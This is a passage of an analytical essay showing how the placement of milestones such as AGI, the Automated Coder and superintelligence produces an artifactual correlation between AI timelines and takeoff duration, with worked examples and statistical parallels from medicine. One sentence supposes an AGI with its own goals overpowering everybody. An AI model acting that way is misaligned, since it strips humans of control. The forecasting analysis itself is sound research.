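# How Milestone Definitions Create Correlation Between AI Timelines and Takeoff Speed

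## Timelines, takeoff and the milestones that mark them

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence usually include a timeline and a takeoff duration. A timeline is the date when a forecaster expects AI to reach some milestone, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all cognitive tasks as well as human professionals. A takeoff is the period of rapid change around that milestone, and its duration is the calendar time between the milestones chosen to mark its start and end. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) in 2037 has an AGI timeline of 2035 and, if they measure takeoff between those two milestones, a takeoff of two years.

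Forecasters sometimes claim that short AI timelines go with fast takeoff. That may be true, but the arrival date and the length of takeoff both depend on where the forecaster puts the milestones. Moving a milestone can change both at once, and the resulting correlation can look like a fact about how AI develops.

### One path, two readings

Forecasters get both numbers in the same way. They assume some scale for measuring AI capability, and a capability path, which is the level of AI on that scale as a function of time. Then they choose thresholds on the scale. The date of a milestone is the first moment at which the path reaches the milestone's threshold. Write A for the date of the start milestone and B for the date of the end milestone. The takeoff duration D is

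D = B − A

A fast takeoff is a small D. Tables of "takeoff speed" often list years, so a larger number means a slower takeoff. "Short timelines go with fast takeoff" therefore means that D is positively correlated with the date of the milestone the speaker uses for their timeline, which might be A, B, or a date between them.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* works through a simple case using effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose that some weaker AI takes 10^30 operations to train with 2020 algorithms, and AGI takes 10^36. Suppose also that spending on training grows by 30% a year, the computation that a dollar buys by 40%, and the efficiency of algorithms by 40%. These are continuous growth rates, so they add up to 110% a year, and a millionfold increase takes ln(10^6)/1.1, or about 12.6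 years. If the weaker AI arrives at the start of 2030, then A is 2030, B is the middle of 2042, and D is 12.6 years. The calculation doesn't determine which weaker AI to use, and a more demanding choice would make A later and D shorter on the same path.

The choice of threshold matters most to people who think the milestone is close. According to a post on the AI forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence, changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone whose timelines are a few years long. The post's milestone is full automation of AI research and development, which the leading AI company has reached if it could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. A cutoff of 5% would have given a later date.

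### Definitions by capability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one of the best-known definitions of takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines it as the transition from human-level general machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* reports that he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. In this definition, A is the arrival of human-level AI and B is the arrival of superintelligence.

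Bostrom's "human baseline" is fairly modest. It is the ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technology of a developed country today, according to a passage from his book quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias by Robin Hanson, an economist who disputes the argument. Bostrom places three milestones above this baseline: the crossover, after which the system's own actions drive most of its further improvement; a level at which one system matches the whole of human civilisation; and strong superintelligence. He treats the speed of this climb as optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). He expects effort to rise once human-level AI attracts money and attention, and to rise faster once the AI supplies the effort itself, while recalcitrance probably falls, so he concludes that a fast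 or moderate takeoff is likely. The argument concerns what happens after human-level AI.

Other writers measure roughly the same interval but label its length differently. In a note for the Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure takeoff from near human-level AI to AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They call a takeoff fast if it lasts days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. A six-month takeoff is therefore fast for them but moderate for Bostrom, which is a good reason to compare takeoffs by their length in years instead of by these labels.

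Davidson puts the interval earlier. In his main write-up, for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when that share reaches 100%. Most of the words in that definition do some work:

- A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. A plumber's choice of how to tackle a leak counts, even though turning the wrench does not.
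- The percentages weight each task by its economic value in 2020, which Davidson measures by what people earned while doing it.
- "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their workflows and could make them within a year if they treated this as a priority.
- "Automate" is stronger than "perform". AI can perform a task if it is capable enough, but it can automate the task only if there is also enough hardware to run copies in place of all the people who do it.

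The 20% threshold corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, assuming that output is about $100 trillion and half of it pays for labour. Davidson calls the number fairly arbitrary. He thinks 5% would be too low, because a few one-off successes such as automated driving could reach it, and 50% too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then. The median takeoff on this definition lasts 2.9 years in his simulations. Takeoff lasts 0.8 years or less in a tenth of them and 12.5 years or more in another tenth.

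Davidson's interval ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, at AGI. AGI in Davidson's sense can perform every cognitive task, and his end milestone also requires enough hardware to run it everywhere. He chose this interval deliberately, because he thinks the larger disagreement is about the climb from AI that is below human level but hugely important to AI at human level. His best guess for Bostrom's interval is that superintelligence follows AGI in less than a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarizes the two intervals together, as about three years to go from 20% to 100% and significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

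In one future that fits those guesses, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2040 and all of them at the start of 2043, and superintelligence arrives nine months later. AGI arrives in 2043 under either definition of takeoff, but D is three years on Davidson's and nine months on Bostrom's. Two people who agree on every event in this future could therefore report takeoffs that differ by a factor of four.

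The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the word AGI. The group's current model, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced, has a ladder of more specific milestones instead:

- The Automated Coder (AC) can do all the coding work of a leading AI project. The test is to put it into a present-day project, take away the human coders, and give it 5% of the project's computing capacity. The project should then go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.
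- The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research and development. Its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, is as good as if every researcher in a present-day project were as skilled as the top one.
- The Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) goes further beyond the project's best human researcher. The gap between the two is twice the gap between the best researcher and the median one.
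- TED-AI, short for Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the present-day United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI computing capacity.
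- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) could take over the same 95% of jobs at a much higher standard. It is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the AC test more plainly, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

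People who use the same milestones can still measure takeoff from different ones. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, forecasts takeoff from AC to ASI. In December 2025 he gave a 30% chance that this would take less than one year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts the time to AC or SAR as timelines and the time from SAR to ASI and beyond as takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had his medians for AC and SAR one year apart in December 2025. Switching from Lifland's starting point to METR's would therefore shorten his takeoff by roughly a year without changing what he expects to happen.

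TED-AI is the milestone closest to what most people mean by AGI, and it falls between the start and end of the interval under either convention. The group describes the model's translation from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough, so a date for TED-AI or ASI deserves less trust than a date for AC.

### Definitions by economic impact

All of these milestones concern what AI can do, or could do if organisations deployed it. Other definitions time the effect that AI has actually had on the world. The best known comes from Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.)

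This fits the notation a little awkwardly. On a strict reading, A is the end of the first four-year doubling, B is the start of the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff is slow if A comes first, whatever the size of D. Davidson turns the same idea into a graded measure by taking the ratio between successive doubling times. If world output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. By his estimates, no doubling since 1913 has had a ratio as high as 2, and the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3. His best guess for the AI transition is a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, which would be higher than any in his table of the past seven thousand years. He also uses a simpler economic measure, the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%.

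AI's capability can rise faster than its impact, or the reverse, and Davidson gives examples of both. If AI becomes very capable within a year, but regulation and safety concerns keep it out of most of the economy and then ease over several decades, the capability takeoff is fast but the impact takeoff is slow. If companies adopt more advanced systems more quickly than they adopted earlier ones, impact can rise faster than capability. In the extreme case, regulation blocks nearly all economic effect until an AGI with its own goals overpowers everybody.

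This can happen without any obstacle. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that other things drive. The AI part can grow for a long time before it visibly changes the total. In an invented example, AI accounts for 1 unit of world output out of 100 and quadruples every year, while the rest stays flat at 99. Total output over the next four years is 103, 115, 163 and 355. It more than doubles in the fourth year, and no four-year doubling has finished before that year begins. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, although AI's own growth rate never changed. A forecaster who timed the same future with thresholds on the AI part alone might well have called it slow.

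The research group AI Impacts says the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous, and the range of start and end milestones supports this.

| Whose definition | Start milestone (A) | End milestone (B) | Where AGI falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level machine intelligence | Superintelligence | At the start |
| Davidson, main measure | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | At the end |
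| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder | ASI | In between |
| METR | Superhuman AI Researcher | ASI and beyond | In between |
| Christiano | End of the first four-year doubling of world output | Start of the first one-year doubling | Not part of the definition |
| Davidson, economic measure | World output grows 5% a year | World output grows 20% a year | Not part of the definition |

### Claims that date and duration go together

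The correlation matters because it affects which combinations of date and pace people prepare for. Davidson expects a faster takeoff to leave less time to respond to warning signs and to do safety work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and to make it likelier that a single actor ends up dominant. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend that safety researchers concentrate on fast-takeoff scenarios, because those will see less work and an extra contribution counts for more. But a plan needs a date as well as a pace. Suppose someone gives even odds that AGI comes before 2032 and even odds that takeoff lasts less than two years. If the two are independent, each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. If they are perfectly correlated, "early and fast" and "late and slow" get 50% each, and there is no reason to prepare for early AGI with a slow takeoff.

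The evidence cited for a correlation comes from four kinds of comparison: between simulation runs, between forecasters, between revisions of one forecast, and between hypothetical futures.

Most of the numerical evidence comes from simulations. In a Monte Carlo analysis, a modeller draws the uncertain inputs at random many times, simulates a future from each draw, and checks whether the futures with early dates also have short takeoffs. Davidson reports a strong relationship between how hard AGI is to develop and how fast takeoff is, partly because an easier AGI leaves a smaller effective FLOP gap, his term for the distance in effective compute between the two thresholds. The AI Futures Project also found that early dates went with fast takeoffs. It measured how quickly AI's speed-up of AI research doubles after full automation. In 17% of all its runs, doubling times shrank at least as sharply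 as in its earlier *AI 2027* model. The share was 35% among runs in which a superhuman coder (a stricter relative of AC) arrives in 2027. Part of this difference arises because the group specified in advance that the parameters for coding skill and research taste should correlate. The group also attributes it to some parameters that strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the coding milestone.

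We can also compare forecasters instead of simulated futures, by collecting a date and a takeoff duration from each person and checking whether those with early dates also expect short takeoffs. This works tolerably for Lifland and Kokotajlo, who forecast the same milestones and whose medians for AC were roughly two years apart in December 2025, although two people are a very small sample. In a larger group, people will define the milestones differently. Someone who applies the word AGI to a weaker system will report an earlier date for that reason alone, and will also report a longer takeoff if they start the takeoff at AGI, as Bostrom does.

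When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model in December 2025, its date for the superhuman coder, with Lifland's median parameters, moved from 2027 or 2028 to the end of 2031, and its median takeoff became slower. The two changes fit the claimed correlation, but the group gives a different main reason for each. The date moved mostly because the new model gives AI a smaller role in speeding up research before full coding automation, and the takeoff slowed mostly because the group adopted a new way of estimating whether progress accelerates afterwards. The next update, in 2026, moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid 2028, and later that year the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. These changes in date are evidence about the correlation only when compared with the matching changes in takeoff.

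Forecasters can also make hypothetical comparisons, which need no data, by imagining two worlds that differ in takeoff speed and working out which reaches AGI first. These comparisons often link faster takeoff to later AGI. Davidson finds this link when he compares worlds in which AGI requires the same effective compute, because in the world with faster takeoff, pre-AGI systems do less to speed up AI development. Kokotajlo's own model links short timelines with fast takeoff, but he is unsure that the link is right. Part of him expects a late takeoff to be extremely fast, since so much computing hardware will have accumulated by then.

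Christiano makes another such comparison in his essay, writing that slow takeoff seems to mean that AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, objected in a written discussion with Christiano about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He argued that the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable is not fixed, because it depends on what one believes about how cognitive ability scales. On the graph he thinks correct, the slow takeoff begins a little before the fast one peaks and reaches its own peak later. Whether slow takeoff goes with short timelines on that graph depends on whether "timeline" means the date of the first large impacts or the date of superintelligence.

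## Calculating the correlation that milestone placement produces by itself

A much simpler graph than Yudkowsky's is enough to calculate how much difference the choice of milestone makes.

Suppose that AI capability starts at zero today and rises by 2 orders of magnitude a year, which would be a hundredfold increase every year on a scale of effective compute. The start milestone is at 4 and the end milestone at 8. Counting in years from today, capability reaches the start milestone at A = 2 and the end milestone at B = 4, so the time between them is D = 2.

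The same calculation works for any straight path. Let s be the start threshold, e the end threshold, g the growth per year, and w the length of any delay before growth begins. Then

A = w + s/g

B = w + e/g

D = (e − s)/g

The milestone definitions set the thresholds s and e, while the growth rate g and the delay w are facts about the world. Changing them one at a time gives the following results.

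| Change | A | B | D | What has changed | Relationship between date and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 2 | – | – |
| Raise the start threshold to 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Definition | Negative with A; B stays put |
| Raise the end threshold to 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Definition | Positive with B; A stays put |
| Raise both thresholds by 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | Definition | None; D stays put |
| Halve the growth rate to 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | World | Positive with both |
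| Add a one-year delay at the outset | 3 | 5 | 2 | World | None; D stays put |

### Thresholds, growth and delay

Raising the start threshold makes the takeoff begin a year later and cuts its length in half. Someone who compares the two forecasts will see a later start and a faster takeoff, which is the reverse of the usual claim. Raising the end threshold makes the takeoff end a year later and last a year longer, so the comparison seems to support the usual claim. In both cases the same systems appear on the same days, so neither comparison provides any information about AI.

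Which date people call the timeline also matters. Raising the start threshold leaves B at 4, so if the timeline is the date of the end milestone, the takeoff halves while the timeline stays the same.

Halving the growth rate delays every milestone and lengthens every interval between milestones, so it creates a real link between timelines and takeoff speed. If possible futures differed only in their growth rates, early arrival and fast takeoff would always go together. A delay is also a real change, but it doesn't affect D. If a government halted all progress for a year before the first milestone and then let it resume at the old rate, both milestones would arrive a year later and the interval between them would stay the same. Differences in delay therefore weaken any correlation, because they spread out the dates without spreading out the durations.

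Raising both thresholds by 2 gives the same A, B and D as a one-year delay. Doubling both thresholds, to 8 and 16, gives A = 4, B = 8 and D = 4, the same as halving the growth rate. So we can't tell from the dates and durations alone whether two forecasters define the milestones differently or disagree about the world. We also have to know what each of them meant by the milestones. Even when they use different thresholds, they may mean the same thing by AGI and disagree about how much effective compute it takes. That disagreement has the same effect on A, B and D, but it is not an artifact of definitions.

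Milestone definitions also affect the measured size of a real link between arrival time and takeoff length. On the original path, halving the growth rate adds two years to both A and D, so takeoff lengthens by one year for each year of delay in arrival. If the start threshold is 6 instead, the same slowdown moves A from 3 to 6 and D from 1 to 2, so takeoff lengthens by only four months for each year of delay. Two researchers using these different thresholds could therefore measure the same cause perfectly and report effects that differ by a factor of three.

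The artifact can also hide a real coupling. One forecaster might expect growth of 2 a year and place the start of takeoff at 4, while another expects growth of 1 a year and places the start at 7. Both place the end at 8. The first reports A = 2 and D = 2, and the second reports A = 7 and D = 1. The second forecaster expects progress to be half as fast at every point, yet reports the faster takeoff.

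### AGI between the thresholds

Most people forecast when AGI will arrive, and AGI may be neither the start milestone nor the end milestone. If AGI is at 6 on the original path, halfway between the two, it arrives after 3 years, 1 year into the takeoff and 1 year before the end. If the forecaster adopts a stricter definition that moves AGI to 7, it arrives after 3.5 years. The time from the start milestone to AGI then grows from 1 year to 1.5, and the time from AGI to the end milestone shrinks from 1 year to 0.5.

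The stricter definition of AGI produces a later AGI date. It also produces a slower takeoff under Davidson's definition of takeoff for Open Philanthropy, where AGI comes at the end, and a faster one under Bostrom's, where AGI comes at the beginning. If takeoff is measured as the whole climb from 4 to 8, it still lasts two years. Each month that a stricter definition adds to the AGI date lengthens the stretch before AGI by a month and shortens the stretch after it by a month.

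*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) measures capability with an index that is 0 at the Automated Coder and 1 at TED-AI, two milestones that forecasters now use. It treats every level in between as a possible milestone, and uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that going from 0 to 1 takes 1.5 years at full speed. If the index rose evenly, a forecaster who put AGI at 0.4 would expect it 0.6 years after the Automated Coder and 0.9 years before TED-AI. A forecaster who put AGI at 0.6 would expect it 0.9 years after the Automated Coder and 0.6 years before TED-AI. The second forecaster's takeoff would be 50% longer from the Automated Coder to AGI and a third shorter from AGI to TED-AI, even though the two agree about when every system will arrive.

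The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that reaching AGI soon does not imply a discontinuous path afterwards. The straight path is an extreme example, because capability grows at the same steady rate throughout. Lowering the bar for AGI from 7 to 6 on this path brings AGI forward by half a year and doubles the time from AGI to the end milestone.

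### The covariance identity

Claims about how AI timelines relate to takeoff speed usually rest on a set of forecasts or simulated futures rather than a single comparison. A simple equation describes how the choice of date affects the correlation across that set.

The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to be above their averages together, and negative if one tends to be above its average when the other is below. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, which measures its spread and is never negative. Dividing the covariance of two quantities by the product of their standard deviations gives their correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

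Since D = B − A, we can write the end date as B = A + D. Then

Cov(B, D) = Cov(A + D, D) = Cov(A, D) + Cov(D, D)

and therefore

Cov(B, D) − Cov(A, D) = Var(D)

This is true for any path and any group of forecasters, whether or not there is a real coupling, as long as the variances are finite. Unless everyone expects a takeoff of exactly the same length, takeoff duration has a higher covariance with the end date than with the start date. So if one convention gives zero covariance between timelines and takeoff, the other must give a nonzero covariance.

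Suppose that the start date and the duration are independent, so that knowing when takeoff begins is no help in guessing how long it will last. Let the standard deviation of A be 3 years and that of D be 2 years. Variances of independent quantities add up, a rule that XYZ Homework's *Online Statistics Education* gives along with the correction for correlated ones, so the variance of B is 9 + 4 = 13 and its standard deviation is about 3.6 years. By the identity, Cov(B, D) = 0 + 4 = 4. The correlation between B and D is

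4 / (3.61 × 2) ≈ 0.55

A researcher who dates AGI at the end of takeoff would find that each additional year before AGI is associated with about 16 more weeks of takeoff. That correlation would be strong enough to report, but it would arise entirely because the time until AGI includes the takeoff.

The same correlation appears in psychology between part of a questionnaire and the whole. *Subscale/total correlations* (2021) explains that if all the items are independent and have equal variance, a subscale's correlation with the total score is the square root of its share of the items. A four-item subscale of a thirteen-item questionnaire therefore correlates with the total at √(4/13), or 0.55. Likewise, the takeoff accounts for 4 of the 13 units of variance in the end date.

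The size of the artifact therefore depends on how uncertain the takeoff is compared with its starting date. If the standard deviation of D were 6 months instead of 2 years, the correlation with B would be 0.16. If it were 6 years, the correlation would be 0.89. The ecology paper *When is a correlation between non-independent variables “spurious”?* (2004) used Monte Carlo simulations to study sums plotted against one of their parts and three other common cases, varying the spread of the shared and unshared terms.

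Suppose instead that B and D are independent, with standard deviations of 3 and 2 years. This would happen if a forecaster first settled on a date for AGI and then separately estimated how long before it the takeoff would begin. Now A = B − D, Cov(A, D) = 0 − 4 = −4, and the variance of A is again 13, so the correlation between A and D is −0.55. Early starts go with slow takeoffs only because a longer takeoff ending on a given date has to begin sooner.

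Which of these two cases counts as "no relationship" depends on what the forecaster thinks is fixed. If takeoff unfolds in the same way whenever it begins, the natural baseline is that A and D are independent. If something outside the takeoff determines when AGI arrives, and the milestone before it is only a point on the way there, it is more natural to assume that B and D are independent. Without an argument for one of these assumptions, there is no reason to treat a zero correlation between either date and D as the baseline.

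If A and D have a real relationship, the artifact adds to it or subtracts from it. In the next table, the standard deviations stay at 3 and 2 years and the correlation between the start date and D varies. In the middle column, AGI arrives halfway through the takeoff in calendar time.

| Start date and D | AGI halfway through, and D | End date and D |
|---|---|---|
| −0.67 | −0.41 | 0.00 |
| −0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
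| 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

In the second row, the same set of forecasts supports all three possible conclusions, depending on which milestone defines the timeline. Short timelines go with slow takeoff if they are measured to the start milestone, and with fast takeoff if they are measured to the end milestone. If they are measured to AGI, in the middle, there is no correlation.

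### Nine forecasters who agree

Definitions alone can produce a correlation as strong as −0.71 on the straight path. For example, nine forecasters might all expect capability to rise by exactly 2 orders of magnitude a year and disagree only about where to put the thresholds. Three start the takeoff at 3 orders of magnitude above today's level, three at 4 and three at 5. Within each group, one forecaster ends it at 7, one at 8 and one at 9. The start dates are then 1.5, 2 and 2.5 years from now, and the end dates are 3.5, 4 and 4.5 years from now.

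Forecasters with the earliest start date expect takeoffs of 2, 2.5 and 3 years, averaging 2.5. Those with the latest start date expect 1, 1.5 and 2 years, averaging 1.5. Across all nine forecasters, the correlation between A and D is −1/√2, or about −0.71, and the correlation between B and D is about +0.71. The correlation between A and D would be −1 if they disagreed only about the start threshold, and the correlation between B and D would be +1 if they disagreed only about the end threshold.

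The figure of −0.71 requires A and B to be uncorrelated and equally spread out. That is possible here because every start threshold is below every end threshold, so A comes before B in all nine forecasts. In a larger group, the ranges of A and B will often overlap, and then the two cannot be independent, because no takeoff can end before it begins. If we draw pairs of dates from one normal distribution and keep only those in which A comes first, A and B correlate at about 0.47, and the correlation between A and D weakens to about −0.52.

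### An accelerating path

Most people who expect a short takeoff expect AI to speed up its own development, rather than to advance along a straight path. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains that a feedback loop accelerates progress only if each doubling takes less time than the one before, even though it starts from twice the level.

The takeoff model behind *AI 2027* had this property. According to the AI Futures Project, each doubling of the factor by which AI speeds up AI research took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The model assumed no growth in computing power after full automation, so all of the acceleration came from better software. As a worked example, takeoff starts two years from now, as before, and the first doubling takes one year. The next three take 0.7, 0.49 and 0.343 years. If the end milestone is four doublings above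 the start milestone, the takeoff lasts 2.53 years.

| Change | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 4.53 | 2.53 |
| Raise the start threshold by one doubling | 3.00 | 4.53 | 1.53 |
| Raise the end threshold by one doubling | 2.00 | 4.77 | 2.77 |
| Raise both thresholds by one doubling | 3.00 | 4.77 | 1.77 |
| Make everything take twice as long | 4.00 | 9.07 | 5.07 |

When one threshold moves, the signs are the same as on the straight path, but the sizes are very different. Moving the start by one doubling changes the duration by a year, while moving the end by one doubling changes it by 0.24 years, or about three months. A milestone's date changes by roughly the change in its threshold divided by the path's speed at that point, and this path is about four times faster at the end than at the start.

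Because the doubling times keep shrinking, all the doublings that could ever follow the start milestone would fit into 3.33 years. Even an extremely demanding end milestone would therefore add at most 0.8 years to the original takeoff. In practice, progress would slow as AI approached the limits of intelligence, but the AI Futures Project leaves this out of the calculation. So for two people who believe in this path, a small disagreement about when takeoff begins changes its length far more than a large disagreement about what superintelligence means.

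This also changes the correlations. There are again nine forecasters, with start thresholds zero, one and two doublings above the original start, and end thresholds four, five and six doublings above it. On the straight path, equal disagreement about both thresholds produced a correlation of −0.71 between duration and start date, and +0.71 between duration and end date. On the accelerating path, the correlations are −0.97 and +0.23. Almost all the variation in duration comes from disagreement about the start, so someone who measures timelines by the start milestone would find a nearly perfect correlation between late timelines and fast takeoff.

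Raising both thresholds together did not change the duration on the straight path. Here it moves the takeoff to a faster part of the path, so the takeoff starts a year later and lasts nine months less. Someone who is strict about all their milestones will report a later and faster takeoff than someone who is lenient, whether the timeline is the date takeoff starts or the date it ends.

The reverse happens on a path that slows down. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's newer model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only improvements in research taste drive progress. With a first doubling of one year, four doublings would then take 5.37 years. Raising both thresholds by one doubling would lengthen this to 6.44 years, so a stricter forecaster would report a later and slower takeoff. The model also includes growing computing power and some further gains from automated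 coding, which make its takeoffs faster than this sequence. The group is far from certain which kind of path is right, since doublings speed up in 38% of its simulations, and the sign of this artifact depends on the answer.

A real change can also look like a redefinition. If each doubling took 0.8 times as long as the last instead of 0.7 times, the start date would stay the same and the takeoff would last 2.95 years. Keeping the ratio at 0.7 and raising the end threshold by a couple of doublings would give the same start date and about the same duration.

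The position of AGI within the takeoff matters in the same way as before, but the effect looks larger. If AGI is two doublings above the start, it arrives 1.7 years into the takeoff, with 0.83 years left. If it is three doublings above the start, it arrives 0.49 years later, with 0.34 years left. The change lengthens the time before AGI by 29% and shortens the time after it by 59%. A forecaster who measures takeoff from AGI could therefore shorten their estimate from ten months to four without changing their expectations about the future.

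### Mathematical coupling

Medical statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades under the name of mathematical coupling. In *Mathematic coupling of data*, Archie (1981) warned that calculating one variable from another can lead to invalid conclusions about how they are related, and listed four ways this happens. In *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) define coupling as occurring "when one variable is part of another". They study how a patient's first measurement relates to the later change in it. The first measurement corresponds to A, the second to B, and the change to D.

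Many trials of drugs for high blood pressure, for example, reported that patients with the highest initial pressure had the largest falls, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients. The relationship disappeared under statistical methods that seemed appropriate. Part of the problem is that the change is the second reading minus the first, so a high first reading makes a fall more likely even if the two readings are unrelated.

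A small simulation by Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022) in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* shows how convincing the result can look. They drew 50 pairs of independent random numbers to stand for people's performance before and after brain stimulation. The correlation between the two sets of numbers was only −0.039, but the correlation between the first number and the change was −0.67 (p < 0.001). In large samples, the correlation with the change would settle at −0.71, the same figure as for the nine forecasters.

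Splitting the sample does not remove the problem. When Lega and colleagues divided their imaginary subjects at the median, the low performers appeared to improve and the high performers to get worse, and both changes were statistically significant. Sorting forecasts into "early" and "late" groups and comparing their average takeoffs could produce a similarly spurious difference.

How large a correlation to expect depends on how the two measurements are related. If they are equally spread out and correlate at r, the correlation between the first measurement and the change is

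−√((1 − r)/2)

This correlation is −0.71 when r is 0, −0.52 when r is 0.47, as in the example with the dates kept in order, and −0.22 when r is 0.9. Forecasts of neighbouring milestones will usually have a high r, because someone who expects one late tends to expect the other late, so the correlation may seem fairly small when the spreads are equal.

Unequal spreads make it worse, though. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, give the general formula. If q is the standard deviation of the second measurement divided by that of the first, the correlation is

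(qr − 1) / √(1 + q² − 2qr)

In the mirror case above, where the end date is independent of the duration, A and B correlate at 0.83, and q is also 0.83. The formula gives a correlation of −0.55, almost twice as strong as the −0.29 it gives for equal spreads at the same r. As q approaches zero, the correlation approaches −1 for any r. The accelerating path moves forecasts toward this limit, because disagreement about the end threshold then shifts the end date by only a few months.

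A relationship can be real even when its variables are coupled. Goldsmith and colleagues defended the claim that most stroke survivors regain a roughly fixed proportion of the movement they have lost. Critics had pointed out that coupling could account for large correlations between initial impairment and recovery. Goldsmith and colleagues checked several real datasets with methods that allow for coupling and found relationships it could not explain. In their view, the mistake is to compare a correlation with zero when coupling alone would produce a different value.

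Not everyone agrees that these correlations should be called spurious. Bartko and Pettigrew (1968), in *A Note on the Correlation of Parts with Wholes*, mention that statisticians have often applied the word to correlations between a whole and one of its parts. Still, if takeoff duration correlates with the end date at 0.55, knowing the end date would help someone guess the duration. But the correlation doesn't show that a late AGI would cause a slow takeoff, or that the two have a common cause.

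### Oldham's remedy

In 1962 P. D. Oldham proposed correlating the change, B − A, with the average of the two measurements, (A + B)/2, instead of with the first measurement, A. The coupling terms cancel because the covariance of B − A with A + B is Var(B) − Var(A). MRC CBU's *An unbiased method of assessing the influence of baseline on change* shows the effect with ten simulated random pairs. The magnitude of the correlation with the difference was 0.60 for the first value and 0.16 for the average.

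Goldsmith and colleagues point out that Oldham's correlation is zero only if the two measurements have the same variance. This suits blood pressure, because if nothing has happened between two readings, there is no reason for the second set to vary more than the first. It suits AI dates less well, because the uncertainty in a later date includes the uncertainty in the earlier one. If A and D are independent and have standard deviations of 3 and 2 years, the variances of A and B are 9 and 13. Oldham's method then gives a correlation of 0.32, even though the start date is unrelated to the duration.

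The table of correlations already contains that number, in the column for AGI halfway through the takeoff. The average of A and B is the date of that halfway point, so Oldham's method amounts to measuring the timeline to the middle of the takeoff. Chiolero and colleagues make the same objection in medical terms. They say the method correctly estimates how change relates to the value midway between the two measurements, but most researchers set out to study a different relationship.

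### Errors in the dates

Random error in people's answers can also produce a correlation, even if everyone uses the same definitions. Suppose a survey asks for the dates of two milestones and subtracts the first date, A, from the second to get the gap, D. Someone who says 2030 for the first milestone might have said 2032 on another day. Any such error in A also enters D with the opposite sign, which pushes their correlation downwards. Lega and colleagues give an example in which the true relationship is almost zero, at 0.01, but random error makes up 40% of the variance in the first measurement. A researcher would then expect to observe a correlation of about −0.39, which would usually count as significant with little more than 25 people.

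If a survey asks for the start date A and the duration D directly, an error in A no longer affects D. An error in D affects the end date B instead, which pushes the correlation between B and D upwards. So the wording of a survey can add its own positive or negative bias to the one that comes from the milestones.

Chiolero and colleagues also describe a real effect that works in the other direction. Children who are already heavy at five often gain more weight afterwards, because whatever made them gain quickly before that age still affects them. Epidemiologists call this the horse-racing effect, since the horse in front is likely to be the fastest and to pull further ahead. Similarly, a high growth rate on the capability path brings the start milestone sooner and shortens the climb that follows, without any change of definition.

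### Lead-time bias

Cancer screening is the closest parallel to moving the start threshold. Doctors often measure survival from the date of diagnosis. In an example from *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening*, screening finds a cancer three years before symptoms would have, so survival after diagnosis is three years longer even though the patient dies at the same age. This is lead-time bias, where the lead time is the gap between detection by screening and diagnosis from symptoms. It produces what Syriopoulou, Gasparini and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing lead time bias due to mammography screening*, call "artificially inflated survival estimates".

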